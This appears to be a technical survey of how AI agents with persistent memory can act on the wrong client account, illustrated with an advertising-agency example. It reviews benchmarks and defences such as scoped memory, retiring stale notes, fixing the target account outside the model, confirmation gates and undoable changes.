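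The researchers searched for scenarios that made the problem as bad as possible, and found that some arguments are far more vulnerable than others. They produced the effect in 42 of 50 real tools that a scanner had flagged as vulnerable and in 3 of 50 that it hadn't. The vulnerable arguments offer a choice that matches a personal trait, such as fast or careful. An account ID offers no such choice, so we can probably infer little about it from these rates. A remembered account number would act more directly, by supplying the value itself.

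*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories from one part of a user's life distort answers about another in conversations without tools. It tested 18 models on 200 pairs of memories and questions. The median failure rate was 53%, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3.

A pair counted as a failure if at least one of three answers failed, which makes the rates look higher than those for a single answer. If all pairs were equally difficult and the answers independent, a model at the median would have a rate $p$ per answer given by

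$$1 - (1-p)^3 = 0.53, \qquad p \approx 0.22$$

Some pairs are surely harder than others, which would put the figure between 22% and 53%. The researchers also used a search procedure to find pairs that caused failures, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably even lower.

One control in PersistBench resembles the replaced condition. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between pairs, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the content of the particular memories caused most of the failures. But they didn't replace a memory with one that would cause a different, predictable error, as client C's number would.

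The benchmark also has 100 questions on which the model should use its memories. GPT-4o failed on only 13% of the pairs with irrelevant memories, but it also failed on 53% of the questions that needed memory. A stricter search had the same drawback. As the researchers raised the required similarity from 0% to 60%, the average rate of intrusion fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%. A low failure rate can therefore mislead, and an agency that tested only contradicting notes might pick an agent that had stopped using its memory.

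*AgentCollabBench* (2026) defines a failure in which private information from one task, customer or project enters a later one, including the reuse of exact strings. For example, a support agent might mention ticket #12345 while helping a different customer. The paper's examples concern what an agent discloses, not which account it changes.

### How often the exact error occurs

There appears to be no published test that puts one valid account ID in an agent's memory, makes another the active selection, and checks which account the agent changes, so nobody knows how often this exact error happens. STALE, the benchmark of hidden changes in a user's life, can't be used to measure the frequency because it scores answers rather than actions. The user reports from Antigravity and Cursor can't be used either, because nobody knows how many tasks went well.

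Even a good test would supply only half of the answer. The share of all tasks that go wrong because of memory is

$$P(\text{conflict}) \times P(\text{extra wrong target} \mid \text{conflict})$$

where a conflict is a task in which the model reads a remembered ID that contradicts the selection. With the invented figure of 7.5 points, and a conflict in one task out of twenty, about 4 tasks in 1,000 would go wrong. The experiments above bear at best on the second factor, and mostly with cases that the researchers picked to cause trouble. The first depends on how many accounts each user handles and how the harness stores its notes. It could be near zero for a shop with one advertising account and high for an agency with thirty.

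Companies that run agents could measure the combined rate from their own logs by counting the calls in which the account ID differs from the active selection and matches a note from an earlier session. Some of these calls would be intentional, so the companies would also have to read a sample and ask the users what they had wanted.

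## What can stop the error in the memory itself?

Nobody knows how often a remembered account number leads an agent to act on the wrong account, but a developer can make the error less likely. The harness can avoid saving the number, keep it out of searches made for other clients, stop using it once it is out of date, or have the agent check it before use.

### What to save

The agency has a list of its clients' accounts. If the harness doesn't save client A's number on day 1, the agent has to look up the account on day 9, and a lookup for client B returns 883-104-5562. A note can still help by recording where to look, such as "Account IDs are in the agency's client list."

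*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub's article about its coding assistant, gives an example of such a note. In it, three files in a project must state the same version of an interface. The note records this rule and the line in each file where the version appears. It leaves out the version itself, so it stays correct when the version changes.

Each lookup requires an extra tool call, and it doesn't help if the harness hides the selection from the model. Some identifiers, such as an order number that a customer mentioned once, aren't on any list the agent can access.

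Saved scripts need separate treatment, because a script written for client A can contain client A's account number. *ShardMemo* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that saves successful sequences of tool calls for reuse and replaces the constants in them with blanks. The agent would then have to fill in the account number each time it ran the script, but it could still take that number from an old note.

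If the harness does save the number, it should save the limits on its use as well. The system in *Who Remembers What?* requires every note to state the situation in which it applies, and adds a scope and a record of the tasks, users and agents it came from. Its scopes cover only users and agents, so the agency would have to add the client:

```
SITUATION   Editing client A's advertising
CONTENT     Ad account: 417-220-9035
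SCOPE       employee_17, client A
SOURCE      session_0412, employee's message, day 1
```

Writing the owner into the note may not be enough. In the same study, simulated users had document preferences, such as file name and date format, that could differ between agents, much as an employee's account number can differ between clients. With one store per user, where a note could name the agent it applied to, the agents followed 37% of the preferences in the main test and 20% on new tasks. With a separate store for each pair of user and agent, they followed 80% and 79%. The full system, with all four kinds of store, reached about 90% on both in its best versions, but cost four to eleven times as much per task as running without memory.

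The study also suggests that the software should set a note's scope, rather than the model that writes the note. To protect private information, the study's system splits each record of an agent's work into a private and a shareable part, gives them to separate writing models, and labels each note by the part it came from. The agency's harness could likewise copy the client from the menu when it saves a note. The label would then be wrong only if the employee mentioned one client's number while she had another selected.

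A wrong label can undo the benefit. The memory system in *NeuSymMS* (2026) labels each fact as belonging to a user, an agent or a workflow, and puts only facts about the user into the model's prompt. If it labeled 417-220-9035 as part of a workflow, the model wouldn't see the number on day 9. If it labeled the number as a fact about the employee, the model would see it whichever client she selected.

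Recording the source of a memory helps mainly after an error. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory store that keeps each item's writer, source system and history of changes. An investigator could use these records to trace "Ad account: 417-220-9035" back to the conversation about client A.

### Filtering before searching

A label protects the other clients only if the harness uses it. Zhao and colleagues' system checks labels before it searches. It divides the store into groups of notes, and each group $j$ has a label $m_j$. For a request $q$, a rule $\psi$ gives 1 if the request may use the group and 0 if not. The search can open only the groups in

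$$\mathcal{S}(q) = \{\, j : \psi(m_j, q) = 1 \,\}$$

At the agency, $\psi$ would be 1 for client B's notes and for general notes about the employee, and 0 for client A's notes. The note containing 417-220-9035 would then stay out of the prompt on day 9, no matter how closely its wording matched the request.

Filtering by client is safer before the search than after it, because a search returns only a few notes. Suppose thirty clients each have a note about their budget, all the notes are equally similar to "raise the budget by 20%", and the search returns five. Client B's note has a one-in-six chance of being among them. A filter applied afterwards would remove the other clients' notes and usually leave nothing about client B's budget. Using the client as one factor in the ranking is riskier still, because another client's note could rank highly if its wording matched closely.

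Zhao and colleagues tested the method on questions about long conversations, using a filter that admitted only notes about the right conversation and speakers. Their system scored about 3 points higher than a simpler trained search on F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. Methods without the early filter could remove inadmissible results only after searching. The test measured answers, not actions, and the researchers supplied the rules and labels, so it supports filtering early but doesn't show how well a harness would label notes by client.

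The harness may not need similarity search to find an account number. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* points out that if a stored relation contains the identifiers of the items it connects, a system can load those items directly. A record linking client B to 883-104-5562 would let the harness look up the number by client.

If the filter admits notes without a client label, "Ad account: 417-220-9035" gets through, but if it excludes them, the agent also loses notes like "Wants reports as bullet points". The harness could instead admit unlabelled preferences and exclude unlabelled identifiers.

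A filter by client also lets through client B's former account and the false note "Client B's ad account: 417-220-9035", because both carry client B's name. It can't remove a default built into a tool. It also hinders the employee when she wants to copy an advertisement from client A to client B, so she needs a way to select both clients.

### Fixing what the agent reads in advance

*Memorix* goes further and selects the agent's files before the task begins, on the grounds that an agent usually works within one project, which largely determines what it should read. Memorix permanently stores every version of every file. A person or an agent assembles a fixed set of files for a purpose, and can combine several sets into one folder. A pointer in the project determines which folder the agent sees.

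The agency could give each client a separate project. Each project's folder would combine the same general notes on the employee's preferences with notes on that client. The harness could then share the general notes across projects without sharing everything, and client B's folder wouldn't contain client A's account number on day 9.

The researchers tested whether this delivers the right version of a document. They gave a model 212 programming tasks, each for a specific version of a software library, and recorded which versions of the documentation each memory system supplied.

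| | Tasks with only the right version | Tasks with only wrong versions | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorix | 100% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Mem0 | 0% | 0% | 60.4% |
| OpenViking | 3.3% | 56.6% | 53.3% |
| MemOS | 0.9% | 82.5% | 51.9% |

Mem0 supplied a mixture of right and wrong versions every time. This may matter because material on the right subject but for the wrong object can be worse than none. In a separate comparison, agents passed 71.1% of tasks for the Torch library with no documentation, but only 37.8% with documentation for the wrong version.

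The comparison favours Memorix somewhat, because an agent chose a suitable folder before each task, whereas the other systems searched once using the task's details. The researchers say this step stands in for a user preparing a project. They acknowledge that an agent can choose the wrong folder when two serve similar purposes. They argue that the choice is visible and easy to reverse, but a wrong folder affects every task in the project until someone notices. If client B's project pointed to client A's folder, the agent would have only client A's number to read.

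### Retiring what has changed

Client B's former account gets past a filter because it belongs to the right client. To remove it, the memory has to recognize that a newer fact has replaced it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, store each fact under a key that states what it is about, such as "client B's ad account". Let $\kappa(x)$ be the key of an item $x$ and $\nu(x)$ its value. Two items conflict if they have the same key and different values:

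$$\text{conflict}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbf{1}\left[\, \kappa(x_i) = \kappa(x_j) \wedge \nu(x_i) \neq \nu(x_j) \,\right]$$

When enough evidence contradicts an active note, TEPA moves the note to an archive that ordinary searches don't reach. An investigator can still look up the old value.

The researchers compared this with other kinds of memory in simulated work where the right tool or the user's preference changed without notice. The table shows the share of tasks completed correctly after a complete reversal.

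| | Keep every note | Keep the latest success | No memory | Retire contradicted notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21.0% | 21.0% | 30.9% | 95.0% |
| Real files and tools | 20.3% | 20.3% | 29.8% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 13.8% | not given | 83.7% | 87.2% |

Memory that kept every note did worse than no memory in all three tests. Keeping the latest success didn't help with the tools, because the old note stayed until the agent found something that worked. The version in the last column for preferences also tries out new notes before using them. Over the whole preference test, it did about as well as no memory, so it avoided the harm from old notes but added no measurable benefit.

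Fixed programs carried out these tasks without a language model, and the researchers supplied the rules for extracting keys. The 95% therefore shows that the method works when the keys are right. In a further test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about plainly stated facts that had changed. Its accuracy was 58.3% when the memory kept everything, and 89.0% both with TEPA and when each new fact overwrote the old one. Overwriting may be all the agency needs for an account number that the employee corrects in plain words.

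TEPA's method of learning from outcomes would suit the agency less well. It retires a note after failures, for instance when two of three recent outcomes contradict the note, and here each failure could be a change to a live account. Worse, the platform reports the change to client A's budget as a success, so a harness that relied on this reply would count it as evidence for the note that caused the error.

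Retiring one note may also leave others that depend on it in place. Suppose the memory holds client B's former account, a note on the budget in that account, and a plan based on that budget. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links such notes so that a change to the first affects the rest, and gives each note one of four states. The old account would become "superseded", the budget "needs verification" and the plan "historical only", while unrelated notes would stay "active". The system keeps the text of every note, because someone may later ask which account client B used last year.

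The researchers tested this on 100 cases, each with six notes and one new piece of information. Each case had three questions: one about the present, one that wrongly assumed the old fact still held, and one about the past.

| | Present | Outdated assumption | Past | All 300 questions | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% | 0 |
| A model rewrites old notes | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% | 100 |
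| Adapted from CUPMEM | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% | 100 |
| Adapted from A-Mem | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% | 100 |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 400 |

PACMI made 3 errors and the next-best system made 29, but the links between notes don't explain most of the difference. PACMI made 11 errors without the step that passes changes along the links, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). Its accuracy fell to 83% without a separate check for outdated assumptions in the question, and that check accounts for the extra model calls.

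The researchers also supplied the links themselves. A real harness would have to infer from ordinary notes that a budget belongs to a particular account, and Wang and colleagues leave that problem unsolved. PACMI ranks retired notes lower instead of excluding them. On questions about the present and questions with outdated assumptions, an average of 34% of the notes it retrieved were still outdated or affected by the change. The labels identify these notes, but an old account number could still be in the model's context.

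### A true note about the wrong client

Neither method would remove client A's number on day 9, because it is still correct. Client B's number has a different key, so the two don't conflict under TEPA's definition, and PACMI would have nothing to supersede.

Broader keys don't solve this. If the harness filed both numbers under "ad account", they would conflict, and client B's number could replace client A's. When the employee returned to client A, the memory would then contain client B's number, and the same error would occur with the clients reversed.

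Only a limit on scope can exclude a note that is true but about another client, so a harness that handles several clients needs to filter notes by client even if it keeps them all up to date.

### Checking a note before using it

Each note in GitHub Copilot's memory cites the lines of code that support it. GitHub chose this over keeping the notes constantly up to date, which it expected to be complicated and expensive at its scale. The harness loads the most recent notes for a project and prompts the agent to read the cited lines before relying on a note. If the code contradicts the note, the agent should save a corrected version, and if the note is right and useful, the agent should save it again with a new date. Copilot uses a project's notes only within that project.

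To test this, GitHub planted false notes whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the notes, but doesn't say how many cases it ran. In trials with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on code reviews was 77% with memory and 75% without. These trials compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the checks contributed.

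At the agency, the note could cite the client list. An agent that checked "Ad account: 417-220-9035" against the list would find the number next to client A's name and learn which client the note is about. The same check would catch the false note that gives the number to client B and, if the list is current, a note that gives client B's former account. But "Client A's ad account: 417-220-9035" is true, so it would pass a check for accuracy alone. The agent also has to check whether the note applies to the selected client. GitHub's prompt covers both accuracy and relevance.

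An agent with many notes may not check them all. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested which ones it checks. In the main scenario, an agent inherits six short notes about a business. One reports that a targeted discount led to a loss of customers and prohibits using it again. A newer record withdraws the prohibition, but the note hasn't changed. The agent may inspect the records behind two of the six notes, including any newer ones. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount tempting, and the agent chooses among five actions.

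Six models followed the outdated note in 77.3% of decisions. The figure was 74.7% in a repetition with new wording and in a scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first run, the models checked the note in 20.1% of cases with the prohibition in place and in 66.9% when Nakayashiki replaced the prohibition with neutral text.

The models usually made the correct decision once they saw the new record. They did so in all 32 cases where they had chosen to check the right note, but in only 2 of the 118 where they had not. When Nakayashiki used one of the two checks on the outdated note, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. With ten other models, the same change raised correct decisions from 92 to 247 out of 250.

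A larger allowance helped too:

| Checks allowed, out of six notes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models checked the note with the prohibition | 5.3% | 17.0% | 41.7% | 88.7% |
| Expected if they chose at random | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% |

A single sentence of advice also helped. In a store with three prohibitions, one of them outdated, Nakayashiki told the models to prefer notes that limit one of the possible actions. With two checks, they then reached the outdated note in 99.7% of cases, and correct decisions rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. Showing the date of the latest record behind each note did not measurably improve results, perhaps because a date shows that something changed but not whether the change matters.

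The 77.3% doesn't estimate how often agents go wrong in practice, because Nakayashiki designed the scenario so that one outdated note decided the result. The advice worked where that note limited the most tempting action, and it might help less elsewhere. An account number can look as settled as a prohibition, so an agent that can make only a few checks might not check it. The agency could tell the agent to start its checks with any note whose identifier it is about to put into a tool call. Nobody appears to have tested that instruction.

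### Removing a note and its effects

Even if the employee finds and deletes the note about client A, the number may remain in a summary or a saved script. The budget that the agent raised to $600 also stays at $600 until someone resets it. Fixing the error completely would mean tracing both the copies of the note and the actions based on it.

Researchers have paid much less attention to this than to saving and finding notes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with persistent memory by the operations each one covers, and a work could count towards several operations.

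| Operation | Works | Share of 435 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 | 62% |
| Writing it | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing its use | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting it | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back its effects | 27 | 6% |

None of the 435 works reports how often an agent recovers after its memory is corrupted, or what resources recovery takes. Only 72 deal with authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action.

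Ding and colleagues point out that their counts aren't a census of the field. But they searched specifically for work on deletion, authority and rollback, so the counts probably overstate the share of such work. The proportion of works that deal with auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026, though the data for 2026 are incomplete.

The survey also proposes rules for memory systems. One is that an item's scope should not expand as the system processes it. The two-account example breaks this rule when the note loses the words "for client A". Another is that deleting an item should also delete everything derived from it, including the saved script.

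### Switching memory off

Removing an agent's memory is the surest way to stop a saved note from causing the error. But agents without memory also choose wrong targets, and they lose much useful information. In *Memorix*, a coding agent solved 44.4% of 99 tasks without memory, 59.6% with the best existing system and 64.6% with Memorix. In *Who Remembers What?*, agents completed 72% of tasks without memory and up to 90% with it. Agents in both studies could draw on earlier work on the same or related tasks, which favours memory. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that no memory was better than memory full of old facts.

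Whether memory is worth the risk depends on how much time it saves and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose it saves three minutes per task, or 50 hours over 1,000 tasks, and causes 4 extra wrong changes in those tasks, the invented rate from the earlier calculation. The agency benefits if the average mistake loses it less than 12.5 hours of work, or the equivalent in money. A budget that is $100 too high for a day probably falls below that limit, but a deleted campaign might not.

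The agency can treat different kinds of notes differently. It could keep the employee's preferences, look up account numbers from the current selection, and switch memory off for tasks that delete things. The agent would have to make an extra tool call to get the account number, but the employee wouldn't have to explain again how she likes her reports.

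## What can stop the error when the agent acts?

Even if client A's account number reaches the model on day 9, the harness can prevent the wrong call. The most reliable way is not to let the model choose the account. The harness reads the account from the employee's active selection and adds it to every call, and the tools have no field where the model could enter a different one.

### Fixing the account outside the model

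With this design, the model would see the two budget tools like this:

```
get_daily_budget()
update_daily_budget(amount_usd)
```

The harness adds client B's number, 883-104-5562, to every call that reads or sets the budget. The note with client A's number may still be in the context, but neither tool has a field where the model could enter it. Both tools need this restriction, because an agent that could still read client A's budget could use it to calculate client B's new one.

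Some products that connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving models access to tools, already work roughly like this. Supabase, which hosts databases, runs an MCP server, the program that offers the tools. A developer can limit the server to one project by putting that project's ID in the server's web address. Supabase's software kit can also remove the project ID from the tools' inputs, so the model doesn't supply it.

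Redpanda's *Sentry Managed MCP Server* describes a server for reading error reports from Sentry, a service that tracks software faults. The developer can restrict the server to one organization in its settings. The server then uses that organization for every tool that needs one and rejects any call that names another. Rejecting the call is safer than silently replacing the wrong ID, because the model can redo the whole task with the right account after it gets an error message. Redpanda's server can't change anything in Sentry, so here the restriction prevents only misleading reports.

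A fixed account is different from a default, which the agent can override. According to an older copy of Sentry's documentation for its own server, a developer can limit the connection to one organization or project, but the tools treat this limit as a default that an explicit argument overrides. An agent that remembered another project's name could pass that name as the argument and reach that project.

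The fixed value can also go out of date. Supabase and Redpanda take it from the connection's settings, not from a menu where the user selects a client. If the agency set the connection to client A on day 1 and never changed it, every call on day 9 would go to client A, even if the model had correctly identified a different client. The harness therefore has to set the account from the active selection at the start of each task, and should keep it until the task ends in case the employee opens another client while the agent is working. Even then, a call could combine the fixed account with another client's campaign ID, because the model still supplies that ID.

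### Tools that leave the choice open

Advertising tools often let the agent reach every account the user can. Google's MCP server for Google Ads has a tool that lists them all, and one of its sample prompts includes the account number. The current version can only read data, so a wrong number would lead to a wrong report. The social network X's server can also create and change campaigns. X points out that the user's login limits what the agent can see, but an agency employee's login covers both clients, so the platform's permission check passes.

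Other tools set a current account for later calls. Adspirer's *Switch Primary Account* describes one for advertising accounts, and Cloudflare has a similar one for its cloud accounts. The later calls don't need an account ID, so the model can't copy a wrong one into them from a note.

But the current account is also a kind of memory. Suppose the agent activates client A on day 1, the server keeps the setting, and the employee selects client B in the agency's interface on day 9. Unless the harness passes on the change, the new budget goes to client A, even though the call contains no ID. Deleting the agent's notes wouldn't help. Two tasks running at once could also interfere if one switched the account after the other had looked up a budget but before it had changed that budget. Adspirer can activate several accounts together, which avoids some of the switching, but something still has to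 pick one of them for each change.

### Tasks that involve several accounts

Limiting the agent to a single fixed account makes tasks that legitimately involve more than one account harder. To copy an advertisement from client A to client B, the employee has to run two tasks and transfer the advertisement herself. Restricting Supabase's server to one project also removes its tools for listing, creating and pausing projects.

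Until June 2026, a developer who wanted an agent to use another account had to stop the session, update the login details on her computer and restart the server (AWS, 2026). In each call, the agent can now name a profile, which is a stored set of login details for one account or role. According to AWS's *Multi-profile support*, the developer lists the permitted profiles at startup. A small program on her machine signs each call with the named profile and rejects any profile that isn't on the list. The developer can then ask the agent to compare costs between a test account and a live one. Because each call carries its own profile, parallel calls can't interfere with each other as they could with a shared current account.

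The agent chooses the account profile for each request, so it can choose the wrong one from the list, perhaps because an old note mentions it. AWS therefore overstates the protection when it claims that "there is no risk of commands reaching the wrong account" because each request specifies its profile. If the agent names no profile, the call goes to the first one on the list. AWS suggests making that one read-only, which would stop these calls from changing anything. It also suggests that developers set their agent software to require manual approval before it uses a live account.

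The agency could treat the copied advertisement in a similar way. The employee selects both clients, and the harness gives the agent read access to client A and write access to client B. A wrong ID could then make the agent read the wrong advertisement, but the agent couldn't change client A's account. But if the employee asks for a 10% increase for client A and 20% for client B, the agent needs write access to both accounts and could swap the two increases. The harness can avoid this by running the request as two tasks, each with one fixed account.

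AWS also lets developers set rules for the order and number of calls. Its *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives examples such as allowing a software release only after a test, or at most three bank transfers in a session. None of the examples compares an account ID with the user's selection. A rule that the agent must look up a budget before changing it would allow the error on day 9, because the agent did look up a budget, but it was client A's. A limit on the number of changes could reduce the damage if the agent repeated the mistake.

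### A gate for uncertain targets

The selected account doesn't always settle the target. If the employee asks the agent to email Alex about the launch, the harness can fix the client but can't choose between two people called Alex. For such cases, Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose an entity-aware gate, a check between the model's choice of a tool and the actual call. It has these steps:

1. Each tool has a list of the targets it requires. Sending an email requires a recipient, for example, while an attachment is optional.
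2. For each target mentioned in the request, the gate collects plausible candidates from sources such as contacts, calendars and recent messages.
3. It gives each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the user's words.
4. It checks whether the best candidate scores high enough and is far enough ahead of the runner-up.
5. It records the evidence for the match, such as an email address or a document's owner.
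6. If a required target is missing or fails a check, the agent asks a question instead of acting.

Let $\hat{e}$ be the candidate with the highest score $s$, and $e_2$ the runner-up. With a threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\delta$, the conditions in step 4 are

$$s(\hat{e}) > \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(\hat{e}) - s(e_2) > \delta$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the margin is 0.2, and the two people called Alex score 0.85 and 0.75. The better match is above the threshold but only 0.10 ahead, so the agent asks the user. The question should include a detail that distinguishes the two, such as their teams, because "Which Alex?" doesn't tell the user whom the agent has found.

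The gate as described could approve the error in the two-account example, because a remembered ID can make the wrong target look certain. If client A's account is the only one with a number in the context, a model might score it at 0.95 and client B's far lower, or not list client B's account at all. Both conditions would hold, and the recorded evidence would be the old note. The gate therefore needs another condition. If $E^*$ is the set of accounts the user has selected, the call may proceed only if

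$$\hat{e} \in E^*$$

An ordinary program can check this by comparing two strings, without relying on a model that has read the same misleading note. On day 9, $E^*$ contains only 883-104-5562, so a call with 417-220-9035 fails the check whatever its score. If the menu shows client B but the employee has typed that she wants client A's budget raised, her selections conflict and the agent should ask which client she means.

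### What the gate's test supports

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested the gate on 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. Five models attempted every task with six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs, 300 per method. Four methods required the agent to act on some target: direct execution, two ways of showing the model fewer tools, and one that first retrieved candidate targets. The other two used the gate and let the agent stop or ask, and one of them also required recorded evidence. The agent never chose a wrong tool in any run.

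| | Task success | Safe success | Wrong target | Detected ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Only tools related to the request | 75.0% | 75.7% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Candidates retrieved first | 74.0% | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

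Task success means the agent carried out the request on the right target. Safe success also counts runs where the agent stopped because the request had no single right target.

The gate prevented every wrong-target action, but mostly by stopping the agent from acting at all. Without the evidence requirement, the gate let the agent act in only 95 of 300 runs. All 95 actions were correct, though by the 3/*n* rule the error rate among these actions could still be as high as about 3%. The drop in task success probably overstates the loss to a user, because the test ended when the agent asked a question, whereas in real work the user would answer and the agent would continue.

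It is harder to tell how many of the stops were necessary. The researchers report an over-clarification rate of 0%, but that measure covers only tasks with a single plausible candidate. In many other tasks, several candidates looked alike but the available information was enough to identify the right one. The published percentages imply that only 25 of the 300 runs had no single right target, so about 180 of the gate's 205 stops came on tasks where the agent could in principle have found the right target. When the same model acted directly, it chose a wrong target in only 78 runs, so for at least 127 of the 205 stops, it had chosen the right target on the same task.

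The comparison also favours the gate, because agents using the other methods weren't free to ask. A plain instruction to ask when unsure might have prevented many of the same errors. The gate used prompts and comparisons between candidates, not a separate program that calculated reliable scores, so the test doesn't show what the threshold and margin contributed.

Even apart from its lack of persistent memory, the test offers little evidence about wrong accounts. Of the 78 errors under direct execution, 40 came from eight tasks in which the right target depended on time, typically a choice between similar calendar events, and 25 came from five tasks with no single right target. The remaining 13 involved similar names, or the same project name in several systems. The tasks closest to the agency's situation involved several similar customer accounts. No method made a wrong-target error on those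 tasks, so the gate had no such errors to prevent. The researchers also built the tasks to be confusing and warn against reading the rates as estimates for real workplaces. Their results do show that a model forced to act on an unclear request usually guesses.

### Asking the user

A confirmation request can catch the error only if the employee can recognize the mistake in it. Compare two versions for the wrong call on day 9:

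```
Set daily budget of 417-220-9035 to $600?

Client A: raise daily budget from $500 to $600?
You have selected Client B.
```

She could easily approve the first. The second shows her the client's name, the old amount and the conflict with her selection. The harness should look up the name and the old amount on the platform, using the ID in the call, because if the model wrote the text, it might put "Client B" above a call that changes client A's budget.

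A confirmation step may not stop the error if it covers something other than the target account or object. Supabase's server requires confirmation that the user understands the cost of a new project before the agent creates it. A user could agree to the cost without noticing that the agent was about to create the project in the wrong organization.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on its cost $c$, the probability $p$ that the action is wrong, the loss $L$ if it is, and the share $q$ of errors that the user catches. Asking pays if

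$$q \, p \, L > c$$

Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, a mistake costs $500, and answering a question takes $1 worth of the employee's time. Without a question, the expected loss is $10 per action. If she catches every error, 1,000 questions cost $1,000 and prevent 20 mistakes that would have cost $10,000. Asking saves money as long as she catches more than one error in ten. If a mistake costs only $100, as when client A's budget is too high for one day, the expected loss is $2 and she has to catch more than half.

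By the same calculation, the gate can be worth using even though it stops often. At $1 each, its 205 questions would cost $205 and prevent the 78 errors of direct execution, so they would pay for themselves if an average error cost more than about $2.63. That holds only for tasks as confusing as the ones in the test. If errors occurred in only 2% of runs, 205 questions would prevent about four.

The user may also catch a smaller share of errors as the number of questions rises. With an error rate of 2%, the right answer is "yes" 49 times out of 50, and an employee who has approved hundreds of correct changes may stop reading. If she then catches only one of the 20 errors in 1,000 questions, the questions save $500 and cost $1,000. Suresh Babu and Indukuri didn't study how users respond to the gate's questions, so their test can't show how large this effect would be.

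The agency can ask fewer questions by asking only when the account in the call differs from the selected account. Suppose this happens in 30 of 1,000 tasks, of which 20 are the errors and 10 are cases where the employee wanted the other account. Thirty questions cost $30 instead of $1,000. The right answer to two thirds of them is "no", which gives her a reason to read each one. This method misses errors within the selected account, such as a change to the wrong campaign, so the agency would need the gate or another check for those.

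### Making changes easier to undo

Some advertising platforms limit the damage by making the agent's first step harmless. Meta's *Ad creation and management* lists tools that create new campaigns and advertisements in a paused state. The user's AI program asks her to confirm before a separate tool activates them and starts the spending. If the agent creates client B's campaign in client A's account, it costs nothing while paused. X's server also creates all campaigns paused. Despins (2026), in *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server*, describes a tool that builds a whole campaign from one prompt and leaves it for the advertiser to review and approve.

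The pause helps only if somebody checks the account before activating the campaign. The agent may use the same wrong ID in its activation request, so that request should include the client's name too.

In the two-account example, the agent changes an existing budget, which a rule about new campaigns doesn't cover. Meta has separate tools for updating existing campaigns and for deleting a custom audience (a saved group of people to advertise to), and it mentions no pause for either. X says that "every write starts paused", but its server also has a tool that changes items already running. Amazon's server lets agents update and delete campaigns as well.

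The agency's harness could add the missing step by saving each proposed change as a draft, together with the old value, and sending it to the platform after the employee approves it. It could do this only for riskier actions. Suresh Babu and Indukuri rate reading as low risk, drafting as medium, sending or updating as high, and deleting or cancelling as critical. The harness could let the agent read freely within the selected account, hold large budget changes as drafts, and always wait for approval before a deletion. The delay would matter little for most budget changes, but it could be expensive if the agent was trying to stop an advertisement with the wrong price.

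If a wrong change goes through, someone has to notice it before it can be reversed. Meta's *Ads MCP Server* gives agents access to an account's activity log, which could help trace the change, but an employee who thinks she edited client B's account has no reason to check client A's log. The harness would help more by reporting each change as soon as the platform confirmed it, with the client's name and the old and new amounts. She would then see "Client A: $500 to $600" while she was still thinking about client B. If the platform spends the extra $100 evenly over the day, a mistake she reverses within ten minutes costs client A about 70 cents.
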